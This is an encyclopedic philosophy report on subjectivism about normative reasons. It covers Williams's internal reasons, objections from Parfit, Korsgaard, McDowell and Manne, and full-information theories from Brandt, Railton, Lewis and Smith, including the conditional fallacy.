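# Subjectivism about Normative Reasons

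## What subjectivism about reasons claims

Subjectivism about reasons is the view that a person has reason to do something only because of what she wants, likes or cares about. Mark Schroeder illustrates the idea in *The Humean Theory of Reasons* with two men, Ronnie and Bradley. Ronnie likes to dance, while Bradley hates dancing and would rather not be around it. There will be dancing at a party tonight, which gives Ronnie a reason to go and Bradley a reason to stay away. The party is the same for both, so the difference in their reasons must come from the men, and the only difference we know of between them is what they like.

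Few philosophers would quarrel with that much. Subjectivists go further and hold that every reason anyone has works as Ronnie's does. The simplest theory of this kind fits in one line:

*A has a reason to do X if and only if X would serve some desire of A's, and because it would.*

"Desire" is a technical term here that covers liking, loving and caring as well as wanting. A "reason" carries some weight, but other reasons may outweigh it. For example, Ronnie can have a reason to go dancing and a better one to stay at home with a sick child. His reason to go dancing is the fact that there will be dancing, and his liking for dancing explains why that fact is a reason for him.

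Each half of the formula faces a different kind of objection. If there are no reasons without desires, someone who cares nothing for other people may have no reason to stop hurting them. And if every desire provides a reason, even pointless or ugly desires do. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, calls these the objections that the theory allows too few reasons and too many. Much of the dispute about subjectivism is about these two objections.

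The closing words, "and because it would", matter just as much. Suppose that a perfectly rational person always wanted to do whatever she had reason to do. Her reasons and her desires would then match exactly, yet the reasons might be producing the desires. For this purpose the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) adds a clause to its definition of the Humean theory of reasons, the usual name for the desire-based form of subjectivism: the desire must be the source of the reason. (The name honours David Hume, though scholars dispute whether he held the view.)

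### From one party to every reason

Schroeder's argument for generalising from Ronnie begins with the word "reason". Ronnie has a reason to go to the party and a reason not to murder, and it would be surprising if the word had two unrelated meanings here, as "bank" does. So it makes sense to look for one explanation that covers both.

Schroeder chooses which cases to study by the rule that, to find out what makes something the kind of thing it is, we should compare it with things that are not of that kind. Someone who looks only at ellipses will notice that they are all round and may wrongly conclude that this is what makes them ellipses, though egg shapes are round too. Similarly, suppose that every human being descends from Eve. Someone who wanted to know what makes one human the ancestor of another would learn little from studying Eve's descendants, since any trait that all humans share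 would look like a candidate. Some reasons present the same problem. If Katie needs help, that is a reason for anyone to help her, whatever they are like, so comparing people cannot show where the reason comes from. But Ronnie has a reason that Bradley lacks, and comparing the two suggests that the difference lies in their psychology.

Schroeder describes the argument as highly defeasible. Promises and family ties also give reasons to some people and not to others, so he needs further argument to show that desires are the better model. One can also keep the person fixed and vary the fact. That Katie needs help is a reason to help her, but that she owns a hat is not, which suggests that the reason depends on her need rather than on anything in the helper's mind. A critic could also accept everything about Ronnie but argue that his liking matters only because everyone has a standing reason,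 independent of desire, to do what they will enjoy. Ronnie's case alone therefore cannot settle whether the rest of our reasons are like his. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, accordingly calls the Humean theory a "parity thesis", meaning that the right account of Ronnie's reason, whatever it may be, also applies to all other reasons.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

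Subjectivism about reasons is a view about normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of doing something. In *Normative Reasons*, Logins gives the example of deciding whether to take work along on a family holiday. The fact that he would make progress on his manuscript counts in favour of taking it, and the fact that he would miss time with his family counts against. The definition doesn't explain much, since "counts in favour of" means nearly the same as "is a reason for", but it does identify which kind of reason is at issue.

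Subjectivism is a claim about normative reasons, which justify an action, rather than motivating reasons, the considerations for which someone in fact acted. If it were about motivating reasons, it would be close to a truism, since what people care about clearly affects why they act. Either kind of reason can be present without the other. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, describes an exasperated parent who hits his child for spilling her milk. The spilt milk explains why he hit her but does not justify it. A man may also have good reason to stop taking his arthritis medicine and still go on taking it. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, combines both possibilities in one case. He imagines jumping into a canal because of a belief that seems to give him a reason to jump, when he actually has none. If he has also failed to notice that the canal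 is frozen, he has a reason not to jump, but this reason does not motivate him.

Philosophers sometimes call a reason "subjective" when it depends on what the person knows or believes, but subjectivists are not using the word in that sense. Suppose that Ronnie and his friend Freddie both like dancing, but only Freddie has heard there will be dancing tonight. If reasons depend on what each man knows, Freddie has a reason to go and Ronnie doesn't. According to subjectivists, both men have the reason because both like dancing, though Ronnie is unaware of his.

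### Valued because valuable, or valuable because valued

In *How to be a Subjectivist*, David Sobel (2017) defines subjectivists as those who think that things are valuable because people value them, and not the other way round. Socrates raises a similar question in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Sobel grants that subjectivism is mistaken about moral right and wrong, since no one's approval could make cruelty acceptable. He finds it much more promising as an account of what is good for a particular person and what she has reason to do, provided that the attitudes in question are her own.

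A person can value something merely by believing that it is good, but Sobel finds it hard to see how that belief could make it good. Chocolate ice cream is better for him than vanilla because he likes it more, and his belief that it is better for him does not seem to explain why it is. He therefore appeals to favouring attitudes, such as liking and wanting, which cannot be true or false as beliefs can. If someone is convinced that opera is a great good but is bored by every performance, the usual subjectivist view is that her boredom bears on whether she has reason to buy a ticket, while her conviction by itself does not. A minority of philosophers in this tradition, including Sharon Street and Dale Dorsey, base their accounts on judgements about value instead.

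Subjectivists think that a favouring attitude can give a reason even when nothing about its object calls for that attitude. A theory can therefore give weight to favouring attitudes without being subjectivist. For example, it might hold that some things are beautiful whatever anyone feels, and that being moved by them is a further good. This theory gives a role only to feelings that the object's beauty warrants. Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, places it on Socrates' side of the question, since the attitudes still take their authority from a prior value. Subjectivists also don't require a second attitude that approves of the first. In one of Sobel's examples, Lila's love of Lagavulin whisky gives her a reason to choose it, whether or not she also wants to be a person who loves it.

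### Whose caring?

People often express the idea behind subjectivism by saying that things matter only if someone cares. "Someone" may mean the person whose reasons are in question, so that nothing gives her a reason unless *she* cares about it, or it may mean anybody, so that nothing gives anyone a reason unless *somebody* cares about it.

William James argued for the wider claim in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an address he gave at Yale in 1891, though he wrote of goods and obligations rather than reasons. He first imagines a universe without minds, where he thinks nothing could be better than anything else because there is nobody for whom it would be better. If the universe contains one sentient being, whatever that being feels to be good is good, since there is no outside standard by which the feeling could be mistaken. If there is a second being with different likes and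 dislikes, the same object can be good by one being's measure and bad by the other's. James holds that no higher moral order determines which of them ought to give way, and that the only source of an "ought" is an actual demand by an actual creature. He concludes that "there is some obligation wherever there is a claim," so even the slightest demand of the weakest creature ought to be met unless another creature's demand conflicts with it.

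The two claims give different results when Katie needs help and a passing stranger does not care what happens to her. Helping her would serve nothing else he wants. He has no reason to help if reasons depend on the agent's own caring, but he has one if anybody's caring is enough, because Katie wants help. The narrower claim entails the wider one, since an agent who cares is somebody who cares, but not vice versa. James's principle that every demand counts for everyone applies to the stranger whatever his attitudes are, and in that respect it resembles the theories that subjectivists oppose.

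"Subjectivism about reasons" normally means the narrower claim, and this report uses the term that way from here on. The wider claim also has defenders and comes up again in connection with morality. An argument that value needs minds, such as James's argument from the lifeless universe, does not by itself show that a person's reasons depend on her own mind in particular.

### Neighbouring views

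Subjectivism differs from egoism, the view that a person has reason to do only what benefits herself. The simplest formula specifies whose desire must be served, but not what the desire must be for. A mother who wants her son to recover, or a man who wants a species of frog to outlive him, has reasons that need not involve personal gain. Hedonism differs even more from subjectivism. Hedonists think pleasure is worth having whatever anyone wants, whereas subjectivists think pleasure, like everything else, gives a person reasons only if she favours it.

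Subjectivists are not relativists about truth either. It is true that Ronnie has a reason to go to the party, whether Ronnie or Bradley is considering the claim. On their view, reasons vary from person to person as shoe sizes do, but there are still facts about them that people can get wrong.

The desire theory of well-being, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, is easier to mistake for subjectivism because desires play a similar role in it. Heathwood argues that one can accept this theory and still deny that desires give reasons in the relevant sense. A person's well-being might be objectively worth promoting, and her desires would then determine only what her well-being consists in. Subjectivism doesn't entail the desire theory either. On a subjectivist view, someone who wants above all to give her savings to strangers has a strong reason to do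 it, whether or not doing so would be good for her.

Finally, the Humean theory of motivation is the psychological thesis that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. Someone can accept this and still think that a cruel man has reason to stop, even though nothing he wants will ever move him to. Drawing a conclusion about reasons requires a further premise, reasons internalism, which holds that a person has a reason only if it is suitably connected to what does or could motivate her. The best-known argument for subjectivism, which philosophers usually credit to Bernard Williams, combines the two. Sobel, a subjectivist, advises against this argument because he thinks that some reasons need not be able to motivate the person who has them.

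### What grounds a reason and what a reason is

Subjectivism also leaves open what being a reason consists in, a question that many discussions fail to separate from the question of what makes it the case that someone has a reason. A utilitarian may say that producing happiness makes acts right without saying that "right" just means "produces happiness". Sobel similarly presents subjectivism as a view about what grounds reasons, and he finds it less tempting as a view about what a reason is. He points out that it is compatible with non-naturalism, the doctrine that facts about reasons are of their own kind and do not reduce to facts that the sciences could study. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon are non-naturalists and leading critics of subjectivism, but on Sobel's reading their non-naturalism plays no part in their case against it.

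Other subjectivists do want a reduction. On Schroeder's theory, to have a reason is just to have the right sort of psychology. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) list him among the realists, who believe that there are facts about what we have reason to do, independent of our deliberations. Heathwood presents the case for such reductions, though his own argument doesn't rest on it. He thinks they appeal because desires pull at people, much as reasons seem to, whereas the fact that an act would lead to knowledge seems inert by comparison. Sobel suspects that philosophers have overrated such considerations as support for subjectivism. He has a point, because although many would welcome a natural basis for reasons, rivals of subjectivism can offer one too, and subjectivists would still have to show that desires are the right basis.

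### Where versions differ

Few subjectivists accept the simplest formula unchanged. One disagreement is about which attitude provides reasons. Ronnie likes dancing, but he probably also wants to dance, enjoys it and thinks well of it, and we cannot tell from his case alone which of these gives him his reason. Schroeder therefore distinguishes a broad Humean theory, on which every reason is explained by some psychological state, from a narrow one, on which that state is always a desire. Harry Frankfurt appeals to caring, by which he means wanting something and being committed to continuing to want it.

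Suppose Sobel wants to drink what he takes to be a gin and tonic, but the glass contains petrol. Most subjectivists don't want to say that this desire gives him a reason to drink, so they appeal to idealisation, on which his reasons depend on what he would want in improved conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposals for these conditions, including full information, a vivid awareness of what is at stake and faultless deliberation from one's existing motives. The improvements have to be procedural, meaning that they may govern how attitudes are formed and fit together but may not dictate what to want. Appealing to what someone would want if she wanted what is worth wanting would concede the dispute to objectivists. Sobel observes that a procedural theory could still be arbitrary, for example if it favoured the desires a person has on Tuesdays or while wearing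 a hat. The idealisation also has to bring out what the person really cares about.

The timing of a desire also matters. A student may not care today about the pension she will badly want at seventy. If only present desires count, she has no reason to save for the pension itself, though saving may serve something else she wants now. If future desires count too, she already has such a reason, but the subjectivist must then explain why a desire she does not yet have should bear on what she does today.

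The last choice is about what determines a reason's weight. According to proportionalism, a reason weighs more the stronger the desire behind it and the better the act promotes that desire. Ronnie's reason to go to the party is then weightier if he longs to dance than if he is only mildly keen, and weightier if there is sure to be music than if the band may not turn up. Subjectivists need not accept proportionalism, though many readers will assume it is part of their view. Schroeder rejects it, and his answers to the objections that subjectivism implies too many reasons and too few both depend on rejecting it.

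The alternative to all these versions is the value-based view, often called objectivism. On this view, some things are worth wanting whatever anyone's attitudes are, and reasons come from that worth. In Heathwood's example, a passer-by has reason to save a child drowning in a shallow pond because it would be good for the child not to die, even if he feels no sympathy and nothing could make him care.

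## Williams on reasons reachable from existing motives

Heathwood's passer-by has a reason to save the drowning child even if nothing could make him care. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1979) argued in *Internal and External Reasons* that nobody has reasons of this kind. He began by observing that "A has a reason to do X" can be interpreted in two ways. On the internal interpretation, the sentence is false if A has no motive that doing X would serve. On the external interpretation, its truth does not depend on A's motives.

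The simplest internal model is the one-line desire formula given earlier. Williams called it "sub-Humean" because Hume's own views were more complex, and set out to improve on it.

### Petrol, gin and the motivational set

Williams gives the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He asks whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams found it more natural to say that the man only thinks he has a reason. He also saw a case for saying that the man does have one, since if he drinks, his desire and belief explain why, just as they would if the bottle held gin. Williams decided that the man has no reason to drink, because an account of reasons should bear on what it is rational to do and not merely on why people act. A desire therefore gives no reason if it rests on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think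 that the act would satisfy it. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle because he falsely believes it is gin, and drinking it would not satisfy his desire for gin.

People can also have reasons they are unaware of. In *Are There Internal Reasons?*, Phan (2008) imagines a bottle of real gin in the next room that the man doesn't know about but has a reason to drink from. Williams added that the unknown fact must bear fairly directly on what the person is doing. Otherwise we would say only that he would have a reason if he knew.

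Williams called everything that can motivate a person her "subjective motivational set". He was willing to call all of it "desire", but warned that the word can mislead, because the set also includes personal loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, none of which need be selfish.

A person's motivational set may not include an interest in getting what they need. Suppose a man needs medicine but does not care about his health, his indifference does not depend on a false belief, and no amount of reflection would change it. Williams accepted that this man has no reason, in the internal sense, to take the medicine. He added that we seldom know all this about anyone. When we insist that a man who seems indifferent to his health has a reason to take his medicine, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well.

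In a later paper, Williams restated the condition to say that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion that he should do it by a "sound deliberative route" from his actual motives. Such deliberation involves much more than finding means to ends. Someone may work out how to fit two things she wants into one week, or which of two conflicting aims matters more to her. She may also make a vague aim specific enough to act on, for example by deciding what would make an evening entertaining. Imagination can change the motives themselves. Picturing a winter in the country in detail may lead one person to stop wanting to live there and another to start.

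### What an external reason would be

Williams took his example of an external reason from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave. Owen's family insist that he join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his existing motives would lead him to enlist. If his relatives know this and still say that there is a reason for him to enlist, they are appealing to an external reason.

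Williams asked what the external claim could mean. The family's military tradition cannot by itself explain Owen's enlisting, since it was there all along while he remained unmoved. If he came to believe that the tradition was a reason to enlist, that belief might explain it. But he would then have acquired a new disposition, so an internal claim would be true of him as well. To understand the external claim, we therefore have to ask what he would come to believe and how. His family's rhetoric might win him over, but the defender of external reasons wants him to change his mind because he considers the matter correctly. Williams inferred that the claim must imply that Owen would come to want to enlist if he deliberated rationally, whatever he wanted beforehand. Williams saw no way for this to be true, because Owen has no motive from which such deliberation could start. If he had one, his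 reason would have been internal from the beginning.

Williams concluded that external claims are "false, or incoherent, or really something else misleadingly expressed." We can still call a man cruel, selfish or imprudent, or say that things would be better if he acted differently. But Williams calls it "bluff" to tell him that he has a reason and imply that he is irrational if he ignores it.

### The argument from motivation

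Most readers have found the following argument in the paper:

1. A fact is a reason for someone to do something only if it could explain her doing it, as the reason for which she acted.
2. A fact could explain her action in this way only if it could motivate her.
3. A fact could motivate her only if she has some desire that the action would serve.
4. So a fact is a reason for someone to do something only if she has some desire that the action would serve.

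Premise 1 has wide support. Robertson notes in *Reasons and Practical Possibility* that many externalists also accept that people must be able to act for the reasons they have. But the premise's plausibility depends on what "could" means. Few would deny that a person could act on her reasons if she were fully rational. Williams needs the stronger claim that she could do so by sound deliberation from her actual psychology, and Russ Shafer-Landau objects that this claim is what is in dispute. Some reasons also seem impossible for anyone to act on, such as the surprise party waiting next door for a man who loves surprises. Full-information theories face the same difficulty.

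Premise 2 is hard to dispute, since acting for a reason involves being moved by it. Premise 3, the Humean theory of motivation, is much more contentious. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, points out that motivation is a causal process, and we normally learn what causes what from experience. Perhaps a belief can move someone without a desire. Finlay thinks desire and motivation are conceptually linked, but he says that this needs an argument and that Williams gives none. Even if every motive involves a desire, deliberation might produce the desire rather than start from it.

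One could avoid these problems by counting any disposition to be moved as a desire. Premise 3 would then be trivial, because if deliberation leads us to a decision, we must already have been disposed so that it could. Parfit remarks that no externalist would mind conceding this premise. But the whole conclusion would then rest on premise 1.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finlay and Schroeder argue that the premises are plausible only if "could" changes its meaning between them. If it means "would if she were rational, or virtuous", premise 3 may be false, because a person's irrationality or vice might consist in lacking certain desires. If it means "would under some conditions, given the attitudes she actually has", premise 1 already assumes that reasons depend on those attitudes. Either way, the argument gives externalists no reason to change their minds.

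### The argument from explanation

Williams probably did not mean to argue this way, since he granted that a belief about reasons can motivate and that imagination can create new desires. Finlay therefore proposes a different interpretation, which the encyclopedia entry also sets out. On this interpretation, Williams's remarks about explanation concern what the word "reason" means. To think that a fact is a reason for someone to act is to think that it would explain her being motivated to act if she deliberated soundly, without error or ignorance. For example, a restaurant called the Alcove serves onion rings the size of doughnuts. This is a reason for Caroline to eat there if it would explain her wanting to after she had thought about it properly.

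An external claim would then mean that some fact would explain why a person was moved to act, whatever her motives were. But no fact can explain anyone's action independently of her motives, so all external claims are false. Owen might well enlist because he believes that family tradition is a reason to. But if he has no motive connected to the tradition itself, the tradition does not explain his enlisting, and his belief is false.

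This version is an improvement because it doesn't need the Humean theory of motivation and allows for beliefs that motivate. Its weak point is the claim about meaning. Finlay and Schroeder suggest that a reason might instead explain why *to* do something, or why doing it is good, rather than why someone would do it. Anyone who understands reasons this way can accept everything Williams says about explaining action and still believe in external reasons.

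Parfit makes the related objection that Williams offers a definition where he needed a substantive claim. If "Owen has a reason to enlist" just means that Owen would be moved to enlist after sound deliberation, then it is trivial that people have reasons to do only what they would be moved to do after such deliberation. This claim also doesn't contradict those who use "reason" to mean a fact that counts in favour of an act. Parfit also objects that the definition leaves out what makes reasons normative, since a person who wonders what she has reason to do is not trying to predict her own motives.

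Williams has some answers to this. He said that internal claims depend "by definition" on the person's motives, but this only fixes what "internal" means. He also claimed that external statements have no other content that could make them true, and an opponent could refute this by supplying the content. As for prediction, Queloz argues in *Internalism from the Ethnographic Stance* (2024) that Williams was describing what makes statements about reasons true, not telling people to consult their motives when they deliberate. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration thinks about other people, not about her own motivational set. Queloz compares this with sight, which depends on our eyes even though they do not appear in what we see. Williams made the same point in 2001, when he denied that an agent must think of something as a reason "in virtue of" his motivational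 set.

This reply deals with the worry about prediction, but the challenge to say what claims about external reasons mean is less effective. Parfit answers that an external reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, and that this idea is too basic to define in other terms. Williams would find this idea obscure, but many basic concepts resist definition, so its obscurity would not show that Parfit is wrong.

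### What reason can do, and conversion

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, distinguishes two doubts about reason. "Motivational scepticism" is doubt about whether reason can move us to act. "Content scepticism", as Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, is doubt about whether reason by itself offers any substantive guidance on what to do. Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian view of ethics, argues that motivational scepticism always presupposes content scepticism. Suppose that reason alone did forbid cheating. A rational person could then be moved by that prohibition, and someone who was not moved would be failing to be rational but would still have a reason not to cheat. We therefore cannot work out what reason requires from what moves people, because we must know what it requires before we can know what would move them if they were rational.

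Williams replied that he had "no basic disagreement" with her. If everyone has a capacity for practical reason that would move them to keep their promises when properly used, then that capacity is part of everyone's motivational set, and everyone has an internal reason to keep promises. According to Finlay, Williams even thought that Kant believed only in internal reasons. The reply is consistent, but it concedes a great deal, because internalism alone no longer implies that reasons vary with what people care about. To reach that conclusion, Williams also needs to show that no such shared capacity exists, but he mostly left it to his opponents to prove that one does.

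John McDowell rejects Williams's assumption that if Owen has an external reason, correct deliberation must be able to lead him to it. McDowell argues that Owen need only come to see the matter correctly, and that this change might happen through conversion rather than reasoning. For example, a man who hears only noise in a certain kind of music may come to love it after years of a friend's company. No argument persuaded him, and perhaps nothing he wanted before would have led him to it, yet he may be right to say that he had been missing something. McDowell's standard for seeing matters correctly is how a virtuous person would see them.

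Williams accepted that he had been wrong to rest so much on the word "irrational". But he still held that a statement about a person's reasons should be about that person in particular, and should not merely apply to him a general judgement about how people ought to be. He had also written in 1979 that there is no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. Some of McDowell's conversions can therefore count as deliberation, but the more of them Williams admits, the fewer reasons his view excludes. McDowell's position faces a difficulty too. Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, observes that it depends entirely on defending the wider idea of good deliberation. McDowell has to say which motives a virtuous person has, and why those are the right ones.

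### Reasoning with someone

Williams later compared the internalist's attitude with that of an imaginative and informed adviser who takes seriously the words "If I were you". Kate Manne has developed this comparison into an argument for internalism, which Brunero reconstructs. Manne starts from the idea that someone's reasons are the considerations that her ideal adviser would be apt to cite when reasoning with her. This adviser is well informed, wishes her well and is better placed than anyone to get through to her. To reason with a person, in Manne's sense, is to treat her as entitled to make her own decisions, rather than as something to manage or work around. If the adviser keeps pressing a consideration that he knows would never move her, however long they talked, he has stopped reasoning with her. So a consideration that she would never come to recognise as a reason is not a reason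 for her. Manne adds that recognising a reason involves being motivated by it to some degree, and internalism follows.

One reply is that an adviser might leave out a point because it would be useless, not because it would be false. Manne rejects this distinction because she thinks the practice of reasoning with people determines what a reason is. Brunero therefore appeals to a different practice, in which two friends discuss whether Bernie should attend UCLA. They can list the points for and against without asking whether any would impress Bernie, and those points also seem to be reasons. Brunero adds that a brainwashed person who is immune to evidence still has reason to believe what the evidence supports. These are good objections because they accept Manne's method and question only her choice of practice.

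Asarnow (2019), in *Internal Reasons and the Boy Who Cried Wolf*, raises a problem about the advice. Philippa is robbing a bank and will succeed only if she shoots the guard. If we were advising her, we would tell her not to shoot, just as we would tell the man with the petrol not to drink it. Internalists want the adviser to correct the man's belief about the bottle but to leave Philippa's beliefs about what is worth doing as they are. Asarnow argues that this difference is hard to justify without controversial assumptions in metaethics or epistemology. Manne's argument was attractive partly because it seemed to need no such assumptions.

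### How close Williams comes to subjectivism

Williams agreed with subjectivists that a person's own motives limit what she has reason to do, and that deliberation may correct her mistakes without telling her what to want. He accepted the unwelcome results, including the one about the man who needs medicine and a similar one about a cruel husband. Harrison and Craig (1998) explain in *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* that he also applied the view to prudence. He thought a person has reason to give the distant future as much importance as the near future only if she happens to care about it in that way.

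But his condition is only a necessary one. Williams later said he thought it was probably sufficient too, but he treated that as a separate question. Phan, following Sobel, adds that the condition tracks reasons but does not explain what makes them reasons, which is what subjectivism is about. Williams's view is closer to subjectivism if Finlay is right about the argument, since Williams would then hold that facts about what could motivate a person explain her reasons. Even so, the motives include any disposition that helps to explain action, and some of these might be ways of responding to values that do not depend on the person.

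Manne's own position shows that one can accept internalism without subjectivism. In Manne (2011), *Not by Reasons Alone*, she allows that objective values ground reasons but holds that a person's desires can cancel them. On such a view, the passer-by's indifference could cancel his reason to save the child, even though that reason would have come from the child's good rather than from his desires. Sobel, by contrast, is a subjectivist who rejects internalism.

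## What a person would want if fully informed

Williams mainly wanted to stop false beliefs from creating reasons. Many subjectivists correct desires much more thoroughly. The man who reaches for the petrol is mistaken about how to get what he wants, but people can also be mistaken about what they want for its own sake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. People can also lack desires because of inexperience. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, though she would love it if she tried it.

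Cases like these have led many subjectivists to base a person's reasons on the desires she would have if she were better informed, rather than on her actual desires. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two options for a person is the one she would prefer if she were fully acquainted with both. Most later theories are about what is good for a person rather than what she has reason to do. But both kinds of theory face the same difficulties, and Sobel believes his defence of idealisation covers both.

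### Four proposals

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test for desires that he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person goes over the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, at times when they could affect her desire. The desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this process or result from it. Suppose that a man who grew up poor still cannot bear to spend money, though he is now rich. If he reminded himself of his bank balance every time he felt the urge to save, the urge might fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational. Nobody may praise or scold the man during the process, because Brandt wanted a test free of value judgements. The verdict therefore depends on how the man's mind happens to work, and a dread of spending that is too ingrained for any fact to dislodge would pass the test.

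In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton relies on advice instead of therapy. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless means-end reasoning. Railton calls the improved person A+. We learn what is good for A by asking A+ what he would want himself to want if he were in A's actual position.

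Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk to settle his stomach. He is homesick and, though he cannot tell by introspection, also dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that clear fluids would soon help, even with the homesickness, and how distasteful Lonnie would find them. So he might wish that, in Lonnie's place, he would want clear fluids rather than milk. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, despite his craving.

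Railton thinks that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts that Lonnie-Plus would rely on, including Lonnie's dehydration, his tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the effects of various drinks, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wishes. Lonnie-Plus would recommend clear fluids because they are in Lonnie's interest. One may therefore doubt whether Railton is a subjectivist in the sense used here, since informed desires seem only to indicate what is good. But many of the underlying facts are about Lonnie's own psychology, and Railton accepts that some people might need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish.

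In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis required less than full information but put more weight on imagination. On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. A woman who is thinking of becoming a hermit would need to know what that life would be like, including how it would feel to wake up to silence in the third month, but she wouldn't need to know everything about the world.

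Michael Smith adds a coherence requirement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thinks a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which requires having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones and deliberating well. Deliberating well includes making her desires more unified. Someone who wants to help a sick neighbour, a bereaved colleague and the victims of a distant flood might come to want to relieve suffering in general, because that desire makes sense of the others. She might also lose a desire that fits with nothing else she wants.

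### Would everyone want the same things?

Smith hoped that these corrections would lead all rational people to the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) describes the problem Smith was trying to solve. Moral statements seem both to be objective and to move people, yet motivation appears to depend on desires, which vary. If all fully rational people would share certain desires, moral claims could be objective and still be connected to motivation.

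In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) separates two claims that Smith makes. The first is that no claim about reasons is true unless fully rational people would converge in their desires. Smith thinks that people who disagree about reasons are disagreeing about a single question, and that a desire that other equally rational people would lack is too arbitrary to provide a reason. He can still allow for differences in taste by treating a person's liking for wine as part of her circumstances, so that all rational people could agree that someone who likes wine has a reason to order it. The second claim is that we can be fairly confident that fully rational people would converge. Smith supports it by pointing to moral arguments that have changed minds, for example about slavery and the status of women.

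Sobel argues that Smith justifies neither claim. In his later *How to be a Subjectivist*, he finds convergence unlikely because immoral people seem mean and selfish but need not be incoherent. Similarly, he thinks it would be surprising if everyone who made something ugly had to be making a non-aesthetic mistake. Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), accepts much of Smith's account of what a reason is but thinks that the desires a person ends up with depend on those she starts with, so two people who begin far enough apart could both reason faultlessly and still want different things. Because Joyce also thinks that moral judgements presuppose reasons that hold for everyone, he concludes that these judgements are untrue.

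The history of moral argument does not establish Smith's claim that fully informed people's desires would converge. The people who changed their minds about slavery may have shared enough sympathy for other human beings to be moved once they stopped believing falsehoods about the enslaved. Their example is little evidence of what someone without such sympathy would want. Smith also needs to explain why a liking for cruelty cannot count as a circumstance if a liking for wine can. A subjectivist can avoid these problems by rejecting the demand for convergence. Improved desires then still give people reasons, but different people may have different ones.

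### The man who thinks he is James Bond

In a 1999 paper on internal reasons, Robert Johnson described a man who believes that he is James Bond. The man has a reason to see a psychiatrist, but if he were fully rational, he would not have the delusion and would have no motive to see one. A theory on which his reasons depend on what would move him if he were fully rational therefore wrongly implies that he has no reason to go. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Hyun's *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* describes it as a well-known problem for theories on which having a reason depends on what would be true in some other situation. The fact that gives the person a reason may be missing in that situation.

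The usual solution is to ask what the ideal self would advise, rather than what he would do. The sane version of Johnson's man doesn't need a psychiatrist, but he can want his deluded self to see one. Railton had already phrased his question to A+ this way, and gave a similar example. A+, who already has all the information, wants no more for himself but may well want A to want more.

The solution creates a problem for anyone who, like Williams, ties a person's reasons to what could move him. The deluded man cannot reach the sane man's advice by deliberating soundly, because once he deliberated soundly he would no longer need it. Sobel, who rejects internalism, can accept this result. Internalists cannot avoid the problem by requiring instead that the actual person be moved by a conversation with an ideal adviser. Hyun imagines a Mrs. Prideful, who would realise that the adviser was far more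 rational than she was and would lose all her ordinary motives, even the motive to eat when hungry. But she obviously still has reason to eat.

One can also ask why the ideal self's wishes should matter to the actual self. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, gives the example of David, who is miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. With full information, David might become a music lover and want his actual self to go. Zhuang objects that going would not benefit the actual David if he feels nothing for music now. Railton can answer this version of the worry, because A+ must consider A's existing tastes and whether A could acquire new ones. If David would be bored at the festival and would stay bored, David-Plus has no reason to send him. But this answer works only if David-Plus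 can set aside his own enthusiasm when he imagines being David. Railton concedes that this may be psychologically impossible, and treats it as a problem of measurement, like the way asking people about their preferences can change those preferences.

### Can one mind compare every life?

In the late 1980s and 1990s, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel raised a more basic difficulty. To rank all the lives open to her, the ideal self must know what each would be like from the inside. Sobel uses the example of first kisses. A person could have had her first kiss with any of several people, but once she has had one, no later kiss can be like a first. Similarly, the contentment of someone who has never left her village may depend on her not knowing what she is missing, so a mind that already contains the memories of a diplomat and a concert pianist cannot experience that life as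 she does.

We might instead suppose that the ideal self lives each life in turn, forgetting the others, and remembers them all at the end. But she would have to judge the villager's life from memory, with a personality the villager never had. It isn't clear what that personality should be, or why its preferences should have authority over the villager.

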